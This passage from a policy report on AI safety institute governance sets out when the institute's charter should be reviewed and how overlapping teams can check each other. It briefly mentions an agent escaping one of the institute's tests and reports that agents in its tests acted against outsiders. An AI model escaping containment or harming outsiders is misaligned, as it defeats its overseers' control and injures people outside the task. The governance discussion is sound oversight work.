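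Some overlap between AISI and the new unit is useful. If an agent escapes from one of AISI's own tests, the new unit can investigate without judging its own mistake. Two teams that test the same safeguards separately can estimate how many faults both have missed by comparing their results. Overlap is wasteful when neither team knows what the other is doing, or when both try to hire the same few biologists. Developers will probably be the first to notice duplication, because they receive similar requests for access from the same government, so the institute should ask them about it every year.

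### When to review the charter

Governments often review a public body after a fixed number of years, but AI can change a great deal between two such reviews. Certain events should therefore trigger one as well:

- The institute moves to another part of government, or ministers change its name or remit.
- Its yearly budget rises or falls by more than a quarter.
- It loses early access to a leading developer's models for more than 30 days.
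- Its own work harms outsiders.
- Staff time stays more than ten percentage points away from the charter for six months.
- Officials stop it from publishing for more than 90 days.
- It fails the same indicator two years in a row.

AISI would probably have met several of these conditions in the second half of 2026. Computer Weekly reports that in July a minister, Ruth Anderson, said AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In August AISI disclosed that agents in its tests had acted against outsiders. It had no access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched the model in September, and it received its extra money in October. Four separate reviews would have taken up much of its managers' autumn, so one review should cover every trigger within six months.

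The move to the prime minister's office deserves particular attention in a review, which could check whether the director can still publish unwelcome results and whether other ministries still share their data.

Someone outside the institute and its parent department should lead the review, with enough technical help to read the test records. A legislative committee or the state auditor could do it. According to Transformer, H.R. 9363 would order a narrower study of whether to move the American centre out of NIST and whether it needs more powers and money. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State Department.

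A review should take no more than two months and end with a decision to keep the charter, amend it, or merge or close the institute. If the reviewers add a task, they should say how many person-weeks it needs and which existing work will stop to free up that time.
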